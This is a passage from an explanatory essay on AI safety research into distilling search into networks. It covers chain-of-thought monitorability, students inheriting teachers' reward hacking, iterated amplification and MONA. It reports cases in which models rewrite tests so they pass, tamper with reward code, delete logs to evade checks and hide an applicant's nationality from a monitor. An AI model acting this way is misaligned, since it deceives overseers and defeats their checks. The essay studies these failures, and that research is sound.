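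AlphaGo Zero's raw network learns to choose moves without the search, whereas a reasoning model learns to write better reasoning and still writes it out when it answers. To copy expert iteration more closely, developers would distill only the final choice, training the model to go straight to the answer that its long reasoning reached.

A chain of thought is also a less reliable record than a search tree. The tree directly determines the program's move, whereas a language model's answer may depend on its written steps or on the calculations within its layers.

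### Visible reasoning in late 2026

Researchers from several AI companies and institutes argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that readable reasoning gives overseers a valuable but fragile chance to notice when a model intends to misbehave. In March 2026, OpenAI still found its models' reasoning generally easy to interpret and monitor.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Some are weakening faster than the institute had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

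One of these properties is the need to write out the working for hard problems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports AISI's finding that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough outside estimate of 15 to 40 minutes on a broader set of tasks. The same researchers had previously forecast that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

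Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. OpenAI told Axios that this was not intentional (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). The reasoning Astra does write can be harder to follow. The Stack quotes the UK's AI minister as saying that testers found its raw reasoning more compressed.

Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), link pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, to the ability to reason without writing out the steps. They measure pretraining by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and find that models with lower perplexity solve harder problems without written steps. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) also finds a strong correlation between perplexity and this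 ability.

Some design changes also make internal search easier. draganover cites a report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. The Sokoban network repeats its layers in a similar way. This repetition removes one of the obstacles described in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, the need for a separate copy of each search step. Astra did particularly well on tasks that require many steps in sequence, as one would expect if looping helps, though this doesn't show that it searches internally.

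Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning shows. A model with more control could use something without mentioning it in its reasoning, which could undermine monitoring even if the model still wrote at length.

*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of less informative reasoning. It also lists several suspected causes, including training against a monitor, accidentally grading the reasoning along with the answer, and reasoning in activations instead of text, but it does not list distillation from search.

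Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning carries information about its output. This stage made three models easier to monitor after earlier training had degraded their reasoning, including one that had learned to compress its reasoning. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. The method needs no human labels and no monitor to train against.

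None of this evidence shows that distilling search caused the loss of visible reasoning. The best-supported causes of models' growing ability to work without visible reasoning are better pretraining and design changes. Of the known influences, training on text written by other models is the most similar to distillation, and it can also pass on unintended traits. But Wang and colleagues link this training to control over written reasoning, which is different from the ability to work without it.

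Distillation could still contribute to hidden reasoning in language models. Leela's network learned from the results of search and developed look-ahead that nobody can read without special tools. If developers trained a language model on answers that took long reasoning to find, but left out the reasoning, they would reward the model for doing as much of that work as possible in its layers. To measure the effect, they could train copies of one model on the same searches, giving some copies only the answers and others the written steps, and then compare how hard a problem each copy can solve without writing anything down.

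## Whether students copy a teacher's faults as well as its skill

KataGo's trouble with rings shows that a search and the network trained on it can share a fault. Board games can't show whether a student would also inherit a bad goal, because designers score game-playing programs only on winning. Experiments with language models that cheat come closer to testing this. The teachers in these experiments are language models rather than tree searches. Researchers prompted, steered or trained some of them to misbehave, and others cheated without encouragement. But the students learn much as distilled policies do, by imitating a teacher's outputs.

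### An exploit, a tendency and a goal

Suppose the hospital's planner earns its 10 points when a scanner at the clinic reads the parcel's label. Its search finds that the robot can hold the parcel up to the scanner, collect the points and leave without delivering it. A network trained on the planner's records could copy any of three things.

- **An exploit.** The network scans the parcel and leaves. If the hospital replaces the scanner with a signature pad, the trick stops working and the network has no other.
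- **A tendency to look for exploits.** Faced with the signature pad, the network finds a way to fool that too.
- **A goal.** The network acts to get deliveries registered by whatever means work, honest or not, and might block a technician who came to repair the scanner.

Researchers have to test the student on flaws that were absent from its training to detect a tendency. A goal is harder to establish, because a large enough set of habits can look like a goal until circumstances change. A student can also acquire a goal its teacher never had, through goal misgeneralisation, so a bad goal in a student doesn't prove copying.

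### Copying demonstrations of cheating

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most natural example of a copied exploit. The task is to combine a set of numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that it always reports success.

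Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which sometimes cheated when it could not find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, as developers commonly do, and 1.2% of those were cheats. They trained smaller models on this data, then trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded passing the test.

After imitation alone, the students almost never cheated. During reinforcement learning, several began to cheat within 100 steps, and one, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of problems. Testing the students straight after distillation would therefore have missed the problem. Without the imitation stage, only two of the eight models learned to cheat, and Qwen2.5-7B was not one of them. Llama-3.1-8B, however, hardly ever cheated even after seeing the same demonstrations.

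The student's method also seems to have come from the demonstrations. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always rewrote the test, while a smaller model that had discovered cheating by reinforcement learning alone always changed the target. The trained Qwen2.5-7B also cheated on a different set of programming problems, where it could see some of the tests, by writing the expected answers into its code. It cheated in 38% of its passing solutions, up from 3% before any of this training. The model seems to have acquired a tendency to cheat, but most of that tendency may come from the reinforcement learning, which had rewarded cheating thousands of times.

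Mia Taylor and colleagues tested imitation without that later stage in *School of Reward Hacks* (2025). They trained models on conversations in which an assistant exploits how its work will be graded, often on tasks that don't involve computers. According to *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), they filtered harmful behaviour out of the demonstrations, but GPT-4.1 still became misaligned more broadly. The students also cheated on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones and ones that called for more serious cheating. Only some of them misbehaved in ways unrelated to cheating.

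*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* measures a similar effect. In one scenario, a drone surveying a burnt warehouse earns a point for every hot spot it detects. It can cheat by lighting a new fire with its welding torch, then deleting the torch from its log before an automatic check. Training GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where this did only minor harm raised its rate of successful cheating on tasks that required serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training it only on tasks without oversight raised its success at cheating that required evading oversight from 23% to 50%. The scenarios share a common structure, so the model may partly have learned how to answer this kind of question. But the exploits differed from task to task, so the model could not have cheated this widely just by memorising particular tricks.

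These results are good evidence that a student can learn a tendency from examples of exploits, but weaker evidence about its goals. A model that cheats in many settings might be trying to maximise its score, or it might have learned to answer as a dishonest assistant would. Broad misbehaviour that earns no reward fits the second explanation better.

### When cheating stays narrow

In *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open-weight models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, with reinforcement learning in programming environments with many different flaws. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet their scores on six tests of wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage and helping malicious users, stayed near zero, apart from one test that Kimi had sometimes failed before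 training.

The models also cheated less inventively than we would expect if they had a general drive for reward. In one unfamiliar environment, they could exploit the file that computed their score. They did so on the few occasions when they came across it, but they usually did not look for it. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had mostly learned a set of tricks, but acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have produced something more general.

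Other results from reinforcement learning are mixed. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce an Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage and deceive. Their models learned to cheat fairly reliably but did not consistently become misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the wider misalignment and reduced it by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting.

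None of these students was copying a teacher, so the results don't directly contradict those of Mia Taylor and colleagues. Imitation may even be riskier in this respect, since both of Yudelson and Ivanov's models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them to imitate examples of bad behaviour instead.

### Honest answers from a teacher told to cheat

Removing the cheating from the training data is an obvious precaution, and it worked in *Countdown-Code*. Khalifa and colleagues deleted every cheating solution before the imitation stage. Qwen2.5-7B then hardly ever cheated during reinforcement learning, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly, the best result of any method they tried. They could identify the cheating solutions because arithmetic expressions are easy to check.

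Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, found a case where the same precaution failed. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. They told the model to pass the tests even if this meant cheating, and it cheated 28% of the time. They discarded every cheating answer and checked many of the rest by hand, which left 146 honest ones. They then trained the same model on these answers without the instruction that had encouraged cheating.

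After training, the model cheated more than before on new problems of exactly the same type. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training examples, cheating fell.

The reasoning before each answer is probably the explanation. The model mentioned the tests in half of the examples, and in about a third it stated that it intended to pass them. In one, it noticed that a test wrongly gave 20 as the minimum of 10, 20 and 0, considered adding a special case for it, and then wrote a correct program. Training on such an example rewards the model for considering the cheat as well as for rejecting it. A reader of the post suggested training on the programs alone, and the researchers agreed that this would be a valuable experiment.

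Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. Cheating increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often. In every case, the model trained without the instruction cheated more than the one trained with it. The effect therefore doesn't depend entirely on the teacher and student being the same model.

This experiment shows that a student can acquire a tendency to cheat from data that contains no successful cheat. The finding is narrow, since the researchers tested only the kind of cheating the teacher had considered, and the results don't bear on goals. But they suggest a problem for training on written search records, which contain rejected options by design. Deleting the trips that went through intensive care would not remove the records of a planner considering that route and rejecting it.

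The two results are compatible. Khalifa and colleagues' teacher was not told to cheat, so its honest solutions probably contained little trace of cheating, while Azarbal and colleagues' teacher reasoned about cheating even when it answered honestly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). In their main experiment, a language model was instructed to love owls and then continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed everything except the numbers and trained a copy of the original model on the lists, without the instruction. After training, the student was more likely to name the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

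The size of the effect varies a great deal. A replication in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen model on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. The share of the student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4% with the default system prompt, and to 97.9% when the prompt called the student ChatGPT in both training and testing. In the main tests, a preference for dolphins did not transfer at all.

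*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cheating. The test is a chess game against an engine so strong that the model can win only by hacking, for example by overwriting the position. The researchers added a fixed vector to a teacher's activations to steer it until it tried to hack in every game. The steered teacher then generated 100,000 lists of numbers, and three students learned from them.

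| Model | Games in which it tried to hack |
|---|---|
| Original model | 10.9% |
| Students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers | At most 7.3% |
| Students of the hacking teacher | 58.3% |

The lists contained no chess and no exploits, so the students can't have copied a particular hack from them. The original model could already hack and sometimes did, and the training made it much more likely to. This is the clearest case of a tendency passing on its own, but the researchers tested it only in the game they had used to steer the teacher. In that game, a student with the goal of winning would behave the same as one that had only become more likely to tamper with files.

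What a student copies depends partly on the targets it is trained on. In the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the chosen token alone. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random network, training on the chosen tokens alone failed. AlphaGo Zero's network also learns from probabilities for every move, so the targets that make a student stronger may also pass on more of its teacher's unwanted traits.

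### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. If a teacher and a student start with the same weights and the teacher then changes slightly, training the student to imitate the teacher on any data will move the student's weights in the teacher's direction, under suitable conditions.

A network with a single output shows why. Suppose the student starts with the weights the teacher had before a small change *d*, and let *g* list how much the output changes with each weight. On any input, the two outputs differ by about *g*·*d*. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of (*g*·*d*)*g*. The movement along *d* is proportional to (*g*·*d*)², which is never negative. If the student had started with different weights, the gap between the outputs would no longer be *g*·*d*,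 and the step might not move the student's weights in the direction of *d*.

Experiments mostly find that traits hidden in a teacher's outputs don't pass to a different kind of model. Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher's preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues trained a Nemotron model on outputs from a Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters. The Nemotron model's accuracy stayed at about 9.5%, although it could learn the task when trained on it directly. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest that the instruction that gives the teacher its trait acts much like a fixed shift in the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar shift. A different model would represent the same concept differently, so the traces the shift leaves in the numbers the teacher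 generates wouldn't lead that model to the same trait.

Students can also pick up a preference from a teacher that started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained tens of thousands of small students on number lists and counted those whose preference rose above that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Transfer between different models was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, but these included probabilities for animal names. When the researchers excluded the names for one such pair of models, almost none of the preference transferred.

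The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the student's standing instruction differed between training and testing. It also disappeared when they retrained all the student's weights instead of adding a small set of new ones. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full retraining, but in a much smaller model. The trait the student picks up can also differ from the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher's favourite colour sometimes raised the student's liking for a similar colour more than for the original, so a test for the teacher's exact fault could miss a related one.

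For planners, the risk depends on what guides the search. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network shared no starting weights with Stockfish, so it probably couldn't inherit faults this way. In expert iteration, an earlier version of the student guides the search, which is close to the theorem's setting. But the search changes that earlier version's policy before the student copies it, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

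### A test with a planner as the teacher

No published experiment appears to have tested these three kinds of copying with a tree search as the teacher. The closest is *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), which used expert iteration, with the model as its own teacher, on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In one version, the model could try a task several times and learn from its earlier attempts, a crude form of search, before the researchers trained it on the results. In two of three runs, the trained model tampered with the code that calculated its reward, though only rarely. In the single-attempt version, it never did, but two of those three runs stopped before reaching that task.

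*SpecBench* (2026) provides evidence only about the teacher, since the study did not include a student trained on the results. Its coding agents searched for programs that scored well on a set of tests. Longer searches did not reliably remove cheating, and the worst cases often became more severe, because a longer search has more chances to find a cheat that scores well.

A full test would start with a planner whose scoring rule contains a known flaw, and a second planner with the flaw repaired. Researchers would train identical students on each planner's choices, on its preferences among all the options, and on written records of its search. Further students would learn from the flawed planner's data with every exploit removed. The researchers would then give all the students three tasks:

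1. The original flaw, to detect a copied exploit.
2. A new flaw that needs a different method, with the old one repaired, to detect a tendency.
3. A situation in which the old exploits no longer raise the score and an unfamiliar action does, followed by one in which the score no longer counts for anything, to see whether the student's behaviour follows the score.

Results for policies distilled from planners could differ from those for language models. A planner's recorded choices contain the exploits its search found but not the search procedure itself. A network trained only on those choices might copy each exploit without tending to look for more, unless it learned to search internally. A language model has already been trained on many descriptions of cheating, so it can recognise a handful of exploits as examples of it. Researchers could test these explanations by training both a language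 model and a network with no previous training on the same planner's records.

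## Iterated amplification and MONA: training methods that copy foresight on purpose

A student can pick up its teacher's tendencies along with its skill, so developers could try to make distillation safer by choosing a teacher whose foresight they trust. Two proposals take this approach. Iterated amplification builds a strong teacher out of a person and many copies of the student. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) trains an agent one step at a time, so its foresight has to come from an overseer's opinion of each step.

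### A loop with a person in it

Paul Christiano designed iterated amplification for tasks too hard for one person to do or judge, such as setting economic policy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which an agent learns to answer questions.

1. A person receives a difficult question and splits it into easier ones.
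2. Copies of the current agent answer the easier questions.
3. The person combines those answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The agent trains to predict the combined answer directly from the question.
5. The improved agent supplies the copies for the next round.

The first agent can be weak, as long as there is a reason to trust it, for example because it has only learned to imitate a person. Suppose it does one person's work, and the person in the loop asks the current agent two easier questions each time. If the copying is perfect, the second agent does the work of three people, the third of seven and the tenth of 1,023.

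Christiano's essay *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) presents AlphaGo Zero's training loop as a proof of concept for this one.

| Part of the loop | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast policy | The network's move probabilities | The agent, answering at once |
| Slower and stronger teacher | A tree search guided by the network | A person helped by many copies of the agent |
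| Copying | The network learns the search's preferences | The agent learns the combined answers |
| Source of the goal | The rules of Go | The person's judgement in splitting questions and combining answers |

Christiano and colleagues call the last row the key difference between the methods. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces a training signal that already exists, while iterated amplification has to build one. Christiano replaces the tree search because he thinks using one to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with what its users intend. Giving a well-meaning agent longer to think might make it more capable while keeping it aligned.

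Without an outside goal, iterated amplification also lacks an outside check on errors. A game of Go ends with a winner even if both players move at random, so the results eventually correct the network's mistaken forecasts. Nothing comparable corrects a person who combines the answers badly. A reply in the discussion of *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* accepted that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" in this sense and more likely to be stable.

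Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without such a check. They used five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 connections, with a simple program in place of the person. The agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. The loop was therefore stable on these tasks, but a program split the questions, so the experiments did not test whether people can split up real problems this way.

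While the loop runs, an overseer can read every easier question and its answer, much like a planner's log. The overseer loses this record once the agent is finished, just as when AlphaGo Zero's network plays without its search. Christiano and colleagues expect that the finished agent will generally not follow the steps the team used. They consider this useful because solving a problem in separate pieces can be very inefficient.

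### Whether good intentions survive the copying

The safety argument for iterated amplification is inductive. If the current agent has good intentions, then the team made of a person and copies of that agent must have them too, and so must the new agent trained to match the team. A failure at either stage carries forward because the faulty agent helps write the answers used to train its successor.

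In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a team has the same intentions as its members. A large team might carry out an advanced mathematical method even though each member knows only algebra. The members could not tell whether the team was using the method for good or ill, so their good intentions would have no effect on how the team used it. Christiano, whose replies appear alongside the objections, agrees that well-meaning parts don't guarantee a well-meaning whole. He argues that harmful aims come from particular optimisation pressures, and that the task is to combine agents without introducing those pressures. He says experiments will have to settle whether hard problems can be split up in this way.

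Yudkowsky objects to the copying stage because, during training, developers can check what an answer does much more easily than they can check that it does nothing else. They can run a program and confirm that it solves a Rubik's Cube, but they would probably not notice if it also used the computer's memory to transmit radio signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would not write such a program, but an imitation that is only good enough to fool a human judge might do anything the judge can't detect. Imitating someone perfectly is also harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a program that beats a historical Go master than one whose moves a scholar could not tell from that master's. Yudkowsky concludes that a sufficiently accurate imitator would have to be a powerful AI that developers already had reason to trust.

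A network can also match its teacher while having a different goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization* called this the inner alignment problem when the network is a mesa-optimizer. Suppose the team's answers in training were always both true and convincing. An agent that aimed only to convince would match them as well as an honest one, and would differ from it only on questions where the truth is hard to believe. A penalty for unacceptable behaviour doesn't fully solve this because, as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out, it gives a guarantee only on average, and only if the agent's later situations resemble those in training.

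Christiano accepts that perfect imitation is unrealistic and relies on two other measures. One is informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer judges the agent and can see some of its internal reasoning. The amplified team could be this overseer, since it should always be somewhat more capable than the agent it trains. The agent might also share some of its weights with a network that explains its actions. The other measure is reliability, which means finding situations in which the agent would behave badly before it meets them, or showing that there are none. Researchers could search for such inputs, try to prove properties of the network, or study its internal calculations. Christiano hopes that, with both measures in place, an imperfect copy would make mistakes because it is less capable than the team, but would not pursue a harmful aim. In the same exchange, he says he would be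 "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if either measure proved impossible.

The work on Leela's chess network gives some support to informed oversight. Sandmann and colleagues checked the network against its search, and developers who kept the amplified team could check the agent against that team in the same way. The work is less encouraging about reliability, because researchers still have to examine such networks largely by hand.

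Safety measures of this kind could also make the method slow. One reader of Christiano's essay thought safe copying would be the hardest part of the method, and gave OpenAI only a 30% chance of building a highly capable agent this way within ten times the time needed to build an unrestricted one.

### Training an agent one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to control what foresight an agent can learn, instead of building a better teacher. The method is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through several steps that achieve nothing separately. For example, an early step might disable the equipment that checks a later one. Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward, which doesn't work for a strategy that nobody recognises as bad.

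In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action *a* in situation *s* that maximises

*r*(*s*, *a*) + the expected value of *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + *γ*³*r*₃ + …

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at later steps, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that can give distant rewards less weight. MONA favours the action that maximises

*r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*).

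The first term is again the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can spend weeks on this estimate, consult experts or ask the agent to explain itself, but must not look at what happened after the action.

Suppose the hospital robot is taking a parcel to the clinic, where each scan of the label earns 10 points. A camera closes the order when it detects the first scan. On the way, the robot can push a linen trolley in front of the camera. This loses the robot 1 point but lets it scan the same label twice. The overseer sees neither harm nor benefit in moving the trolley and expects an ordinary delivery, worth 10 points, whether or not the robot moves it. With *γ* = 1, the totals for the first step are as follows.

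| First step | Reward now | Later reward | Approval | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive straight to the scanner | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Push the trolley in front of the camera | −1 | 20 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the trolley, while MONA teaches it to drive straight on. This works even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as they see no advantage in moving the trolley. But if the overseer thought that moving it tidied the corridor and added 2 points for that, the robot would learn to push it, because pushing would score 11 points and driving on would score 10. And if a nurse had already left a trolley in front of the camera, the robot would still learn to scan twice, because that exploit is rewarded within a single step.

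Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. The ordinary objective gives an agent an incentive to influence every later situation and reward, whereas MONA limits that incentive to the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An agent trained with MONA may therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

### Three test environments

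Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments, each built to contain a multi-step exploit. The first two used Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks, with the same rewards for both methods. In these tasks, the methods differed only in whether the reward for the second step affected training on the first.

| Task | Exploit | Ordinary training | MONA |
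|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a programming problem, then a program that passes them | Write tests that are correct but far too easy | Higher measured reward, poor programs | Lower measured reward, better programs |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide using only the summary | Convey the nationality indirectly | Decisions that depend on nationality | Decisions that do not |
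| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera and push in more than one | Learned the exploit | Pushed in one box |

In the programming task, a separate set of tests showed which programs worked. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent often wrote the same trivial test ten times, then wrote a program that passed it without solving the problem. The MONA agent also tried such strategies during training but did not adopt them.

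The loan task gives the clearest measurement, because the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored close to this limit, and the ordinary agent scored well above it. A second language model checked the summaries and found almost no mentions of nationality. Yet when the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary agent described the same finances either more favourably or less favourably, and its later decision changed accordingly.

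Farquhar and colleagues present this as an agent learning to evade a monitor. But in one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the agent still conveyed nationality indirectly. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce hidden communication between two steps, but not that pressure from the monitor caused it.

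In the box task, set on a grid of 16 squares, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent's training looked. Looking further ahead made the exploit more common. A fully short-sighted agent avoided it but needed good approval to complete the task, and it succeeded less often when the researchers added random errors to the approval. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without the exploit. In another test, MONA trained the exploit out of an agent that initially always used it. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and does not merely keep the agent from discovering the exploit.

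### A learned overseer

In the box task, the overseer's approval came from a program that already contained the best way to complete the task as intended. Real overseers have no such program. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced it with a learned overseer. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely each action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to the exploit, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

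| Training | Used the exploit | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The figures in the first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they confirm the published result without repeating the training. The last row comes from a new but very short run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. That agent usually failed to do anything useful. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of exploits may be weak evidence about MONA. With more training, the agent might have learned the task, the exploit or neither.

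One of the learned overseer's two models was also trained specifically to recognise the exploit. MONA is supposed to work without that advantage, since it is meant for exploits that nobody can recognise. The result mainly shows that building a good overseer is an unsolved problem, even on a grid of 16 squares.

### Teachers that learn from results

Training a network one step at a time is not enough to make it safe, because expert iteration also trains this way. Expert iteration differs from iterated amplification and MONA in its teacher. In AlphaGo Zero, the teacher is a search that draws on the results of past games, so a winning strategy can enter the policy even if no human understands why it works.

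Suppose the hospital's planner finds the trick with the trolley. It records "push the trolley" as the best first action, and a network that copies the planner's decisions one by one will learn to push the trolley. The network's own training doesn't take into account what happens after each decision, but the decisions it copies already reflect the planner's search over later steps.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a teacher of this kind in the loan task. They replaced the overseer's opinion of each summary with an actual result. A frozen copy of the model read the summary and made a decision, and the score for that decision became the approval. Although they still trained the agent one step at a time, it learned to reveal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen copy's decisions came to depend on nationality. This teacher is far cruder than a tree search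 because it explores only one continuation of each action, but like a planner, it tries an action, follows it forward and scores the result. The student learned the multi-step exploit from this teacher despite having no long-term incentive of its own.

Approval can depend on results to different degrees. In the most cautious version, overseers approve only steps from which they could complete the task themselves. In the main experiments, approval instead reflected how useful an action seemed, and the overseer did not need to know how to finish the task. An overseer could also consult a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders might notice the hidden nationality in a loan summary and correctly predict a high score, which would lead the overseer to approve an exploit without understanding it. If the overseer bases approval on the observed outcome,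 MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

An amplified team could also serve as MONA's overseer. It could recognize the value of more strategies than one person can, so the agent could learn more of them. The arrangement would depend on the team's intentions, and therefore on the same induction that Yudkowsky disputes.

### The price in capability

Leading players at first took AlphaGo's move 37, in the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, for a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer using MONA would probably have given it low approval. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with their method would find such moves difficult or impossible to learn. In Go this would be purely a disadvantage, because the rules define winning exactly, so a strange move that wins is still good. When the reward only roughly measures what people want, a strange action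 that scores well may be a discovery or an exploit, and MONA gives up such discoveries to avoid exploits.

The agent can still become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for each action equals the future reward that a human expert would earn after it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent that perfectly maximises immediate reward plus this approval will do at least as well as the expert in every situation. It chooses the best next step assuming the expert will take over afterwards, while an imitator only repeats the expert's step. If developers then measured how well the new agent did and used those results as the next round's approval, the improvements would accumulate, as they do in expert iteration, and the agent could again learn strategies that nobody understands.

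### Where the protection ends

MONA does not protect against exploits that fit into one step. In the programming task, Farquhar and colleagues saw some agents write programs that recognised the test questions and returned stored answers, and discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough for an overseer to judge and too small to do serious harm, which becomes harder as agents become more capable.

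A series of steps that each look reasonable can also lead to an exploit by accident. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits, because harmful strategies that look good at every stage should be rare. They can't prove it won't happen, and their theorem covers only the incentives that training creates.

Developers would normally apply MONA to a language model that has been through other training, and that model might carry out a long plan to serve a goal it already had. MONA would not reward the plan's later success, but it would discourage the plan only if the individual steps earned less reward and approval than the alternatives. Iterated amplification has the same problem with an agent that matches the team's answers to serve a goal of its own.

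In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA yet, because developers could probably still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They made an exception for cases where even rare, disguised failures would be intolerable and the developers did not trust their monitor to catch them all. They argued that training an ordinary agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the exploits that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.
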